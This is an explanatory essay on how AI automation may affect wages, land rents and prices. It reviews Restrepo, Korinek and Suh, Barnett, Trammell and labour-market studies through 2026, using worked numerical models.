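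### Could workers as a group lose?

The wage rise in the example is consistent with a general result. Restrepo proves that total wages can never fall below what they would be in an economy with no AI. Imagine that 10 of the 100 workers leave for a zone without AI, where 5 design and 5 assemble. They make 100 units, as any ten workers did before. If they had been adding less than 100 units in the AI economy, their departure would raise total output. But competitive markets already put everyone where they add the most, so moving the ten cannot raise output. They must therefore earn at least 100 units between them in the AI economy.

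The argument is valid for total wages, but not for each person's. In the example, if designers could not do assembly work, their pay would halve to 5 while assemblers' pay would double to 20. Total wages would still rise from 1,000 to 1,250.

The effect on workers also depends on the starting point. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that has no compute, not with the economy of 2026. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. The example supports their doubt. If AI could design but not assemble, 1,000 units of compute would give the 100 assemblers a wage of about 32. Once AI could assemble too, the wage would drop to 20. That is twice what workers earn in the zone without AI, but more than a third less than the assemblers earned before.

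Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would get their marginal product. If the shareholders of AI companies gained overwhelming political power, they might be able to divide income in other ways. Restrepo's proof assumes competitive markets, so it does not cover this case.

Above all, the proof depends on skill and compute being the only scarce inputs. The ten workers can leave and live as before only if the zone has everything else they need. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if production also requires other finite resources, because the zone would then have to bid against the AI economy for them.

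### Comparative advantage

Economists often give comparative advantage as another reason to expect well-paid work to last. This is the principle that each producer should do the work for which it gives up the least. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, accepts that AI may one day be better than people at everything, but relies on this principle to argue that it is still possible, "perhaps even likely", that most people will have good jobs.

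The version of the essay that Smith reposted in 2026 applies this to compute. Suppose one unit of compute can provide a doctor's appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's hour is worth $200. If the same unit could earn $2,000 doing electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would forgo $1,000. The AI should do the engineering and leave the patient to the human doctor, even though it is five times better at medicine.

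Barnett replies in an essay for Epoch AI that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but does not determine how high a wage those gains will support. Someone who will work for almost nothing can nearly always find work. The doctor in Smith's example has a job because compute has better uses, but that does not set a minimum on what the job pays.

In Restrepo's model, the human doctor's pay depends on what compute earns. As compute grows, more of it goes into engineering, where each additional unit earns less. Once another unit would earn less than $1,000 there, its owner does better to offer appointments. AI then does both jobs, and the doctor, who does a fifth as much in an hour as a unit of compute, earns a fifth as much. The doctor gets $180 if a unit of compute earns $900, and $10 if it earns $50.

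The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo made the principle of comparative advantage famous with an example of two countries trading two goods. The example requires only that at least one country specialise completely, as Restrepo points out, though many people take it to show that both should. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and thereby sets their relative price, and here compute corresponds to the larger country.

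Smith argues that the opportunity cost of using AI will rise without limit even if compute becomes abundant. More AI makes society richer, so it will pay more for AI's best uses, and using AI for anything else means giving up more. This is wrong in Restrepo's basic model, where the supply of compute grows along with demand and each unit still earns A. Smith's conclusion is more likely to hold if AI also keeps improving technology, since that raises both A and wages.

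Smith also claims less than his title suggests. In the repost he stresses that good jobs are possible rather than certain, and that they depend on limits that constrain AI but not people. A shortage of chips is such a limit, because people do not need chips to think, but a shortage of energy would constrain both. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after the motor car arrived, but that did not make them worth keeping. Their stables took up city land, and caring for them took time that people could use more profitably elsewhere, so the horse population collapsed.

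### Work that stays human

Restrepo's results could also be wrong in a way that favours workers, if some work has no substitute at any price. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport. A machine that ran 100 metres in five seconds would not put sprinters out of work, because people watch sprinters for the human effort. Restrepo argues that enough compute can make up for the missing human touch in such cases. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they always had access to a superhuman team of experts that knew them perfectly and never tired. His argument seems right for medicine, where most patients mainly want to get better, but it is unconvincing where customers are paying for the human being.

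Even a modest preference for human work would raise total wages if output grew enough. Suppose wages are half of all income today and output grows a hundredfold. If people then spent just 5% of their income on services they would accept only from other people, total wages would be ten times as high as now. However, this money can be spread very unevenly, as in sport, where a few stars can entertain everybody.

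Whether people would keep spending even 5% depends on how their tastes change as they grow richer. Restrepo's production function covers what people enjoy as well as what firms make, and Thompson and colleagues think constant returns are a poor assumption for both. In production, an irreplaceable mineral could hold back growth whatever AI can do. As consumers, people shift their spending towards things like healthcare, education and entertainment as they grow richer. Work that looks supplementary today could therefore take a growing share of spending, and if only humans could do that work, its pay would grow with the economy.

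Thompson and colleagues also object that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. If progress stalled, firms could get more compute only by spending more, and they might never find it worthwhile to automate tasks that are expensive to automate. People would then keep those jobs and earn a share of income from them. But compute may also grow faster than any past trend if an economy can turn its output into more chips, as in the models of explosive growth.

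People are most likely to remain essential in physical work, at least for a time. Tasks that people find effortless, such as walking through a cluttered room or handling a soft object, often take far more computation than logic does, which is known as Moravec's paradox. *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that builders on American data-centre projects earn about 32% more than those on other sites, and that some electricians make $260,000 a year. Bara adds essential physical work to Restrepo's model. If even one such task stays impossible to automate, and the elasticity of substitution between physical and cognitive work is one, the labour share settles at a constant, one half in his example, instead of falling to zero. With an elasticity below one, physical work would limit output, and the labour share would rise towards 100%.

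If the task can be automated but only with a very large amount of compute, the labour share still eventually falls to zero. In Bara's example this takes about 92 years, but that figure is wrong because he enters the world's computing capacity per second as its capacity per year, making it about 30 million times too small. With the correct capacity, the task becomes automatable after about 6 years. He also assumes a workforce of only half a million, and correcting that as well, to the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers, gives a wait of about 50 years. His growth rate for compute, 22% a year, is far below the recent pace.

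The case for a permanent labour share therefore requires a physical task that no machine could ever do. Bara suggests that limits on energy or reaction time in robotics might create one. But human bodies do all this work on a few hundred watts, so it is evidently physically possible. Engineers might still need decades to build a machine that does the work as cheaply as people do.

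## Wages on the way to full automation

Until machines can do every kind of work, wages can be far above the cap that compute eventually puts on them. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this period as a race between automation, which takes tasks away from people, and investment, which supplies the machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise as long as investment keeps up. If it falls behind, they can collapse even before machines can do every task.

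### When labour stops being scarce

Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face. They rank these tasks by complexity, preferably measured by the computation a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a certain frontier, and only people can do the rest. The frontier moves up as computing improves. Production requires all the tasks, which are poor substitutes for one another. For simplicity, they assume that one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker.

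Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who would produce 10 units each without machines, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half. Korinek and Suh's equations then give these wages:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 400 machines | Wage with 800 machines | Wage with 1,600 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | 22.5 | 24.9 | 26.3 |
| 60% | 25.6 | 38.1 | 48.0 |
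| 80% | 10 | 27.8 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 27.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With 400 machines, automation at first raises the wage, because human work is the bottleneck and each remaining human task gets more people. But as the frontier moves up, the same machines have to cover more tasks while the same workers crowd into fewer. Labour stays scarce only as long as

machines ÷ workers > share of tasks automated ÷ share left to people

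With four machines per worker, the two sides are equal when machines can do 80% of tasks. From that point on, a worker earns the same as a machine for the same work.

Wages fall to a machine's pay even though only people can do a fifth of tasks. When machines can do 90% of tasks, the remaining tasks need only 50 of the 100 workers. The other 50 work alongside machines for a machine's pay. They would take a human-only job at any higher wage, so those jobs pay no more either. The level of automation at which wages fall this far does not depend on how easily one task can substitute for another, but that elasticity affects how steep the fall is. In an example from Korinek and Suh with ten machines per worker and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage falls by about 85% as automation goes from 83% to 91% of tasks.

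Restrepo's proof that workers as a group earn at least what they would without AI still holds here, since the wage never drops below 10. But people who used to earn 25.6 would be worse off than before.

### How investment can hold wages up

If automation goes from 60% to 80% of tasks while the number of machines stays at 400, the wage falls by more than half. If the number of machines doubles over the same period, the wage rises slightly, to 27.8. But each further step of automation takes more investment to offset. With 400 machines and 60% of tasks automated, it takes about 6 extra machines to offset one more percentage point of automation, and at 70% it takes 15.

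If investment were instantaneous, wages would rise until machines could do the last task, then drop immediately. With the parameters Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, the wage at 90% automation would be more than nine times its starting level, but reaching it would take about 19 times as much capital. At 100% automation, the wage would be about a third of its starting level, because no task would require human labor.

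Whether that point ever comes depends on how complex human tasks can be. Korinek and Suh consider two possibilities. If complexity has an upper bound, the frontier passes the hardest task on some date and wages collapse, no matter how much people save. If complexity has a long tail, some tasks always remain, and machines take over a steady fraction of them each year. Wages can then grow forever, provided capital grows fast enough. In their simulations capital can grow by 18% a year in the long run, which gives three outcomes:

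- If machines take over up to 9% of the remaining human tasks a year, wages grow at twice that rate. Faster automation is better for workers in this range.
- Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but more slowly the faster automation goes. At 12%, for example, wages grow by 12% a year and output by 18%.
- Above 18%, wages fall to what a machine earns and stay there.

(Korinek and Suh state that workers' share of income goes to one in the middle range, but their growth rates imply that it goes to zero, since output grows faster than wages.)

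The 18% figure is optimistic because it requires people to save 56% of output. They save that much in the model because a machine earns half its cost every year. If they saved 30%, capital would grow by only 5% a year, so much slower automation would be enough to make wages collapse. At 20%, the saving rate Jones and Tonetti assume for a U.S.-like economy, capital would eventually stop growing, and wages would collapse even with automation at 1% a year. Improving technology, which this version of the model leaves out, would soften that conclusion.

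Human brains have finite computing power, so a bound on task complexity seems more plausible than an endless tail of tasks that machines are unable to do. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies might still choose to reserve some jobs for humans, such as those of priests, judges and lawmakers, and find that enough such jobs would keep wages growing. All these results assume that investment can expand every input except labour. A fixed input would bring wages down even with a long tail of tasks left to humans.

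### Four simulated futures

The simulations start with machines doing 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and capital loses 10% of its value a year. Korinek and Suh took the 20-year and 5-year timelines for AGI from a forecast the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in May 2023.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
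|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks a year | Rise roughly in step with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, then a long tail | Collapse early, then start growing again around year 9 |

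After a collapse, the wage is about 64% below its starting level, while output in the baseline AGI scenario grows by 18% a year in the long run. In the bout-of-automation scenario, wages recover because investment continues after automation slows, until there is enough capital to make the remaining human tasks scarce again. People would still face several years of very low pay, and many would not have enough savings to get through them.

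The workers in these simulations are all alike. When Korinek and Suh let them differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most people's pay collapses. Korinek and Suh also find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but the economy would lose a growing share of its potential output.

### Is compute or software the constraint?

In Korinek and Suh's model, a single frontier determines what machines can do. Restrepo separates two possible limits on automation. Firms may know how to automate a task but lack the compute to make it worthwhile, or they may have plenty of compute but no algorithm that can do the task.

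Suppose that in the economy of designers and assemblers, algorithms for both jobs exist from the start and compute grows slowly. The wage stays at 10 while designers move into assembly, climbs smoothly to 20 as compute grows from 100 to 400 units, and then stays there. If the algorithm for assembly instead arrives only once the economy has 1,000 units of compute, the wage falls overnight from about 32 to 20, as in the earlier example.

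Restrepo proves versions of both results for an economy with many skills. When compute is the constraint, total wages rise throughout, and pay for each skill changes without jumps, dipping temporarily while workers leave a task that machines are taking over. When algorithms are the constraint, pay can jump up or down, and automating the last task a group of workers can do always cuts their pay immediately. In the meantime, workers who can do tasks that machines cannot yet do earn large premiums, so inequality may rise sharply.

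The evidence from 2026 suggests that automation is limited mainly by algorithms rather than compute. If compute were the constraint, firms would automate a task as soon as a machine became slightly cheaper than a worker, so they would save little at first. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) finds that firms replacing labour with AI cut the cost of that work by a factor of 20 to 25. A chip shortage raised rents on one-year contracts by almost 40% last winter, but that increase is small compared with the saving. The size of the saving also suggests that labour is still scarce in Korinek and Suh's sense, because beyond their threshold a worker costs no more than the machine.

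AI use also grew very quickly after capabilities improved. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to more than 400 AI models. In September 2025, when Anthropic released a much more capable version of its agent Claude Code, OpenRouter processed 21 trillion tokens. A year later it processed 483 trillion, and the share from agents had risen from 8.5% to 77%. This 23-fold increase may overstate the growth in work done by AI, because agents use far more tokens per request and OpenRouter, which handles about 2% of the world's tokens, may have gained customers from rivals. Still, such growth would have been difficult if compute had been the main constraint on users.

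### Jobs and pay up to late 2026

If algorithms are the constraint, some groups should lose work suddenly while the average worker notices little. The best candidates so far are young people in office jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses monthly payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by 6%. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them.

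It is unclear how much of this AI caused. Jobs exposed to AI tend to need a degree, and comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimated effect, from 18 to 9 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that this adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. A national survey also shows a gap of only 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

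Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, find a relative decline of about 16% in public data on industries, but the same calculation gives 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and 18% for that of 2008–09. A weak job market for beginners could therefore produce much of the pattern without AI. In those recessions, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, which apparently has not happened this time. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, find no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. But graduates who settle for a job outside their field do not count as unemployed, so openings in exposed occupations could still have fallen.

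Studies that look at individual firms might separate AI from the general state of the economy, but they disagree:

- Borri and colleagues match 34.8 million American job postings to 1,784 listed companies and measure exposure by how a company's share price moves with the use of AI agents. After the Claude Code release, companies one standard deviation more exposed had 4.7% lower growth in postings over six months. The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs. Share prices are an indirect measure of who uses AI, and a posting is not a job.
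- Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, use 154 million employment records from 41 countries. Foreign branches of companies that adopted AI ended up with a smaller share of junior staff, but mainly because they employed more senior people.
- Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records. Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell in Denmark as well, but no more at workplaces that encouraged the use of chatbots than at others.

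Pay has barely changed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base salaries between jobs more and less exposed to AI, though their data leave out bonuses and shares, and Borri and colleagues find no fall in advertised wages. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out average effects of more than 2% on chatbot users' earnings and hours, but their records end in December 2024, before agents were widely used. The main exception is a study from the investment firm Apollo. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compares 321 occupations and reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed ones after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. Averages for whole occupations shift when the mix of workers changes, so the payroll data, which can follow the same person over time, deserve more weight.

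We can't tell from any of this which of Korinek and Suh's futures we are in. In their model, workers move freely between tasks and so all earn the same wage. Comparing exposed with unexposed workers would therefore show no difference, even while everyone's pay was halving. Wages in the model also adjust at once to keep everybody employed. Real employers rarely cut salaries and can stop hiring much sooner, so demand for some workers may already have fallen without affecting pay. Steady wages also don't mean that the peak is far off. In the economy with 400 machines, the wage is 25.6 when machines can do 50% of tasks, still 25.6 at 60%, and 10 at 80%.

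## How fixed supplies of land and energy push wages down

In Korinek and Suh's hopeful scenarios, wages keep growing because investors keep adding machines. But machines need land and power, and if either runs short, each new machine adds less output than the one before. Whether wages then fall depends on how fast productivity grows compared with the number of machines.

### Productivity against crowding

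To see this, add capital to the valley's production function:

output = A × N^a × K^b × T^c, where a + b + c = 1

A is productivity, N is effective labour, and K is other capital, such as factories and roads. T is an input in fixed supply, which could be land or, for at least some years, energy. Under competition, each input's exponent is also its share of income, so landowners receive a fraction c of total output.

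The wage is the marginal product of labour, which here is a × output ÷ N. Suppose N and K both grow at a rate g while T stays the same. Output then grows at the growth rate of A plus (a + b) × g, and the wage grows more slowly than output by g, because N is growing too. Since a + b equals 1 − c,

wage growth = growth of A − c × g

If machines and capital grow by 30% a year and c is 0.05, productivity has to grow by about 1.5% a year to hold the wage steady. With c at 0.10, it has to grow by about 3%. (The rule is exact for continuous growth. If 30% is the increase from one year to the next, the figures are 1.3% and 2.7%.)

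Economic historians apply the same rule to human populations. *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era* suggests that in the half-century before Germany's unification in 1871, technology there improved fast enough to offset the effect of population growth on real wages. Population growth may itself have helped by enlarging markets and spreading new farming methods.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue that when productivity does not keep up, the effect on wages depends on whether investment can expand every input. If it can, capital grows in step with machine labour and the human wage may not change. If some essential input is fixed, it eventually limits growth, real wages fall, and its owners collect all the rents. They call this the "return of scarcity".

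In the valley, the wages that farmers lose go to landowners as higher rent. Adding one machine alongside the 100 farmers raises the harvest by about 5 sacks, and the machine earns about 5. The extra machine also lowers each farmer's wage by a fortieth of a sack, so the farmers together lose 2.5 sacks, and land rents rise by the same amount.

Faster productivity growth may bring workers only temporary relief, because it also attracts investment. When productivity rises, machines earn higher returns, so investors build more of them. With a steady saving rate, machines and capital can grow at rate g in the long run only if output does too, which requires productivity, A, to grow at exactly c × g. The wage then stays constant at the cost of owning and running a machine that does the same work. Malthus described a similar process in farming, where an invention such as the plough led to more people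 rather than more machines.

Korinek and Suh simulate the effect of a fixed input by giving it a tenth of all income in their business-as-usual scenario, in which machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks a year. Wages in this scenario rise forever without the fixed input, but with it they peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. Because the input is fixed, each extra machine earns less than the last, so investors stop at some finite number of machines per worker. Automation, however slow, eventually passes the point where that many machines can keep labour scarce. The simulation leaves out other technological progress, which would delay the peak.

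### How replaceable the scarce input is

So far c has been constant, which is true only if the elasticity of substitution between the fixed input and everything else is one. For other elasticities, the rule becomes

wage growth = growth of A − (fixed input's share of income ÷ elasticity) × g

If the elasticity is below one, the fixed input's share also rises as machines multiply. The table starts with landowners receiving 5% of income and leaves out productivity growth. The last column shows how fast productivity would have to grow to stop the wage falling further if machines and capital were growing by 30% a year.

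| Machines and capital, multiplied by | Wage, elasticity 1 | Wage, elasticity ½ | Landowners' share, elasticity ½ | Productivity growth needed, elasticity ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 89% | 48% | 34% | 21% |
| 100 | 79% | 2.8% | 84% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.04% | 98% | 59% |

At an elasticity of one, machines and capital would have to multiply by 10^20 before the wage fell to a tenth of its starting level. At one half, they would have to multiply by only 44, which takes less than 15 years at 30% annual growth. At two, the landowners' share shrinks and the downward pressure on wages fades.

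The small share of income that natural resources receive today is therefore weak reassurance about future wages. It suggests that fixed inputs matter little near current conditions, as Trammell (2025) notes in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, but it is much less informative about an economy with a hundred times as many machines.

Historical evidence on the elasticity is mixed. Wilde (2012), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production*, used the timing of plagues to estimate it for pre-industrial England and found a value significantly below one. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* points instead to modern resource prices, which stayed stable while productivity grew. It attributes this stability to producers learning to use scarce inputs more efficiently or to combine them differently.

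Stable prices may also reflect new mines and oil wells, so they don't cleanly measure how easily one input replaces another. Preindustrial England is also a poor guide, because most of its production was farming. For energy, a low elasticity of substitution seems more likely in the very long run, because engineers can reduce the power a computation needs but can't eliminate it, however much capital they use.

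If the elasticity is below one and land's share keeps rising, Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to respond to the shortage by concentrating on ways to save land, until in the long run all technological progress is land-saving. The economy then grows only as fast as inventors can raise output per hectare.

### Barnett's argument

Barnett's essay for Epoch AI, published in January 2025, combines these ideas into an argument that wages will probably fall below subsistence in the long run. It has four premises:

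1. AGI can substitute for people in all work, including any new jobs that appear.
2. Some essential inputs, such as land and energy, are in limited supply, and investment cannot expand them.
3. Innovation has physical limits, so productivity cannot keep offsetting the shortage forever.
4. A machine can live on less than a person, so machines can go on multiplying after wages have fallen below human subsistence.

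The first premise is close to the definition of AGI. To support the third, Barnett calculates that productivity growth of only 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 after 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing that a limit exists, but it does not show that the limit will matter this century. To support the fourth, he points out that people get tired and lose concentration, so an AI would get more done with the same energy even if its hardware were no more energy-efficient than a brain.

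Before innovation runs out, Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years, because a larger population of AIs would also do more research. The wage rule shows how strong this effect might be. On the average figure from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, technology grows about a third as fast as research effort. If research effort grows in step with the number of machines, then

wage growth = (⅓ − c) × g

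With g at 30% and c at 0.05, wages rise by 8.5% a year. Wages rise in this case whenever λ/β, which was one third in Bloom's data, is greater than c. Growth explodes under the same condition when production and research are both automated. A growth explosion would therefore raise wages while it lasted, even with a fixed supply of land.

Korinek and Suh find that automated research makes wages soar in a version of their model with no fixed input. They do not combine this with the version that has a fixed input, but they think fixed inputs will eventually hold back both production and research. This could start to hurt workers early. If the elasticity is one half and land's starting share is 5%, then once machines and capital have grown about fourfold, the fixed supply of land lowers wages more than innovation at Bloom's average rate raises them. Research aimed at saving land would delay this.

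Barnett also makes a short-run argument that does not depend on land. AI systems may multiply faster than the railways, factories and other capital that make labour productive. Suppose labour gets 60% of income, other capital 35% and land 5%. If effective labour grows by 30% a year and other capital by only 5%, the wage falls by about 10% a year unless productivity growth makes up the difference. Barnett acknowledges that AGI could help build the missing capital, so the gap might not last.

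Besides his one-in-three forecast for 2045, Barnett puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence before 2125 at about two in three. Both figures are his own judgements, not a model's output. He allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage anything important.

The forecast for 2045 requires wages to fall very fast. A wage that starts at 20 times subsistence and drops by 10% a year takes roughly 30 years to reach subsistence. If effective labour doubled every year while other capital still grew by 5%, it would take about 12 years. The forecast for 2125 is easier to defend because it leaves time for land or energy to become the main constraint.

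Both forecasts are about wages, and Barnett is broadly optimistic that other income would replace the lost pay. But he does not rule out people losing their property through expropriation or violent revolution, in which case they could not rely on wages instead.

### Why full automation need not lower wages

Trammell argues that a machine that does a worker's job for the price of a kilowatt-hour does not necessarily destroy the worker's wage. The common view that it must assumes that something is in fixed supply. If nothing is, the same kilowatt-hour can now produce a great deal of valuable work, so the owners of power stations can charge a lot for it. The machine is then no longer so cheap, and the worker's labor may be worth as much as before.

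In his analysis, the effect of full automation depends on how output responds when labour and capital both double, and on how closely machines can substitute for people.

| When labour and capital double, output | Machines are perfect substitutes for people | Machines are good but imperfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Less than doubles, for example because land is fixed | Wages fall | Either is possible |
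| Doubles | Either is possible | Wages rise |
| More than doubles, for example through specialisation | Wages rise | Wages rise |

If robots are perfect substitutes for workers and no input is fixed, adding robots is like adding people, and a larger population with proportionally more capital earns the same wage as a smaller one. Wages rise if robots are expensive compared with the equipment workers use, because most of the new capital then goes into equipment, and fall if robots are cheap.

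*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), which also assumes constant returns to scale, estimates that more automation in today's economy would raise average wages but reduce labour's share of income, although workers in some sectors could lose. A fixed input weakens the case for higher average wages, because more machines would leave less land or power for each worker.

Wages can also fall without a fixed input. Trammell points out that some capital, such as a carpenter's tools, makes workers more productive, while other capital produces goods or services without workers. If the second kind improves much faster, investors will put their money into it. The carpenter ends up with fewer tools and lower pay, even though the economy has more capital than ever.

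Barnett commented under the essay that Trammell's conditions for falling wages were almost exactly his own. Trammell took no position on how likely those conditions were, but thought this shift of capital might make him more pessimistic than Barnett. Optimists and pessimists therefore disagree mostly about facts, namely how much land and energy will matter and what investors will choose to build.

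Workers who need the scarce input themselves may be worse off even if their wages hold steady. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of housing near city centres, where richer people can outbid them. According to a model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rent on such fixed goods only if people spend less in total on automated goods, which leaves them more money to bid for the fixed ones.

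### A refuge without AI still needs land

Restrepo's proof that workers as a group cannot lose from AGI assumed they could leave for a zone without AI and live as before. Workers in the valley might try this after 1,500 machines have arrived, when the wage is 1.25 sacks and a hectare rents for 20 sacks, four times the old rent.

If ten farmers set up a machine-free zone, they would need 10 hectares to farm as they used to, which would yield 100 sacks. But the rent would be 200 sacks, because the land earns that much with machines. Each farmer could afford only a sixteenth of a hectare and would earn 1.25 sacks on it, the same wage they set up the zone to escape.

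Restrepo's fallback argument for this case is that if the ten leave with their own land, they can still produce 100 sacks. In a competitive economy, they and their land must therefore earn at least 100 sacks if they stay. They earn 212.5, with 12.5 from wages and 200 from rent. Across the whole valley, wages and land rents together rise from 1,000 sacks to 2,125, excluding what the machines earn. Restrepo concludes that AGI cannot make "us" collectively worse off, because we own the land just as we own our labour.

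Total income doubles, but the income of someone who owns no land falls from 5 sacks to 1.25. A farmer who owns land gains 15 sacks of rent per hectare and loses 3.75 in wages, so a quarter of a hectare is enough to break even. With 100 hectares for 100 people, that is a quarter of the average holding. If a few families own all the land, nearly everyone ends up poorer.

Restrepo also expects AGI to expand the supply of limiting inputs such as land and energy. This is plausible for energy, since machines can build power stations. AI can do less to increase the amount of land, though better crops and taller buildings would get more out of each hectare.

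### What happened to the horses

In the early 1980s, the economist Wassily Leontief expected the human role in production to shrink, just as the role of horses in farming had shrunk after tractors arrived.

The United States had about 4 million horses and mules in 1840 and more than 20 million in 1900. Railways raised the demand for horses over this period because goods still had to get to and from the stations. Then engineers built engines small enough for carts and ploughs, and by 1960 only about 3 million of the animals were left. Someone in 1900 who judged from the nineteenth-century record would have wrongly expected machines to keep being good for horses. Predicting future wages from their rise over two centuries of partial automation could be wrong for the same reason.

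When the number of American horses and mules was near its peak, roughly a quarter of the country's cropland grew their feed. Once tractors could do the ploughing, farmers could use that land to grow crops to sell. A horse's wage is its keep, and its work was no longer worth as much as the use of the land needed to feed it.

The analogy is much weaker, however, as a forecast of human welfare. Horses owned nothing, so when their work lost its value they had no other income, and their owners bred fewer of them. People own land and machines, at least for as long as AI systems do not, and can earn income from them even if wages fall. They can also vote for a share of what others own, and they decide for themselves whether to have children.

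Industry surveys estimate that there are now around 7 million horses in the United States, most of them used for riding, showing and racing. These surveys have broader coverage than the old farm censuses, so the recovery may be smaller than it looks. Millions of horses live well on what people choose to spend on them, although almost none could cover the cost of their upkeep by pulling a plough. People without property would be in a similar position if their wages collapsed, but unlike horses, they could argue for their share.

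### Objections to Barnett

An economy can be rich even when many of its people are poor. Critics of Barnett's essay have asked who would buy anything if most people earned next to nothing. The owners of land and machines would, and they might want mansions, spacecraft or more machines, which an economy can produce without selling to the poor. A sudden collapse in wages could well cause a slump while firms adjusted.

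Another objection is that AI is a tool and therefore capital, and more capital has raised wages throughout the industrial age. On this view, people would become managers, each directing a team of AIs, and many more would start businesses. That is a reasonable description of the next stage of automation, as long as the AIs need direction, but Barnett's AGI could also do the directing. Classifying AI as capital does not change the result. Trammell counts robots as capital, and wages in his analysis still fall when machines replace people perfectly and land is fixed.

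Barnett's forecast covers only what work would pay. A civilisation at the physical limits of technology could still meet every human need without effort, which is why critics also find it absurd to worry about wages at that point.

A better objection is that people and machines do not always need the same land. Data centres can be built in deserts, so AI could expand a long way before it competed with farmers for fertile soil. The objection is weaker for energy, because homes and data centres can use the same electricity.

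## Prices of land, housing, electricity and chips as AI demand grows

Workers can become poorer even when their wages hold their value in units of output, if the scarce things they buy become more expensive. In the valley, a farmer who rented a house plot ate no better after a 50% raise, because the whole raise went to rent.

Suppose a tenant earns 100 and spends 30 on rent, 50 on goods that machines can make and 20 on everything else. If machine-made goods halve in price, the tenant saves 25. If the rent then doubles, the tenant pays another 30 and can no longer afford everything they used to buy. Even if machine-made goods became free, the tenant would save only 50, and a rent increase of 50 would cancel that saving.

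Korinek and Stiglitz describe a housing market in which workers lose out even though AI leaves their wages unchanged in units of output. Jobs are in the city centre, and the supply of land nearby is fixed. Rich landowners take the best locations, and workers move to cheaper housing on the outskirts and spend more of their day commuting. Because people need land to live on, workers can lose out even if production needs so little land that wages never fall in the way described in the previous section.

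### When cheaper goods raise rents

It seems obvious that cheaper machine-made goods would push up rents, since people would have more money left to bid for land. In the model in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, that depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. The economy has automated goods, ordinary goods and a fixed amount of land. It also has a fixed total of resources, which people can either consume as ordinary goods or turn into automated ones. In this economy,

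total land rent = k × (total resources − total spending on automated goods)

where k is the amount people spend on land for each unit they spend on ordinary goods. Suppose k is 1, total resources are 1,000 and people spend 600 on automated goods. Land rent is then 400. If automation makes these goods so cheap that people spend only 200 on them, rent doubles to 800. But if people respond to the low prices by buying so much more that they spend 700, rent falls to 300.

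People's choices depend on how quickly they tire of automated goods. The table shows a simulation in which each person has 10 units of resources and making automated goods becomes 100,000 times more productive. The first column shows how much the value of one more unit of automated goods falls when a person has 1% more of them.

| Fall in value | Spending on automated goods, before and after | Land rent, before and after |
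|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 6.2 → 9.95 | 3.8 → 0.05 |
| 1% | 6.7 → 6.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
| 1.8% | 7.2 → 0.09 | 2.8 → 9.9 |

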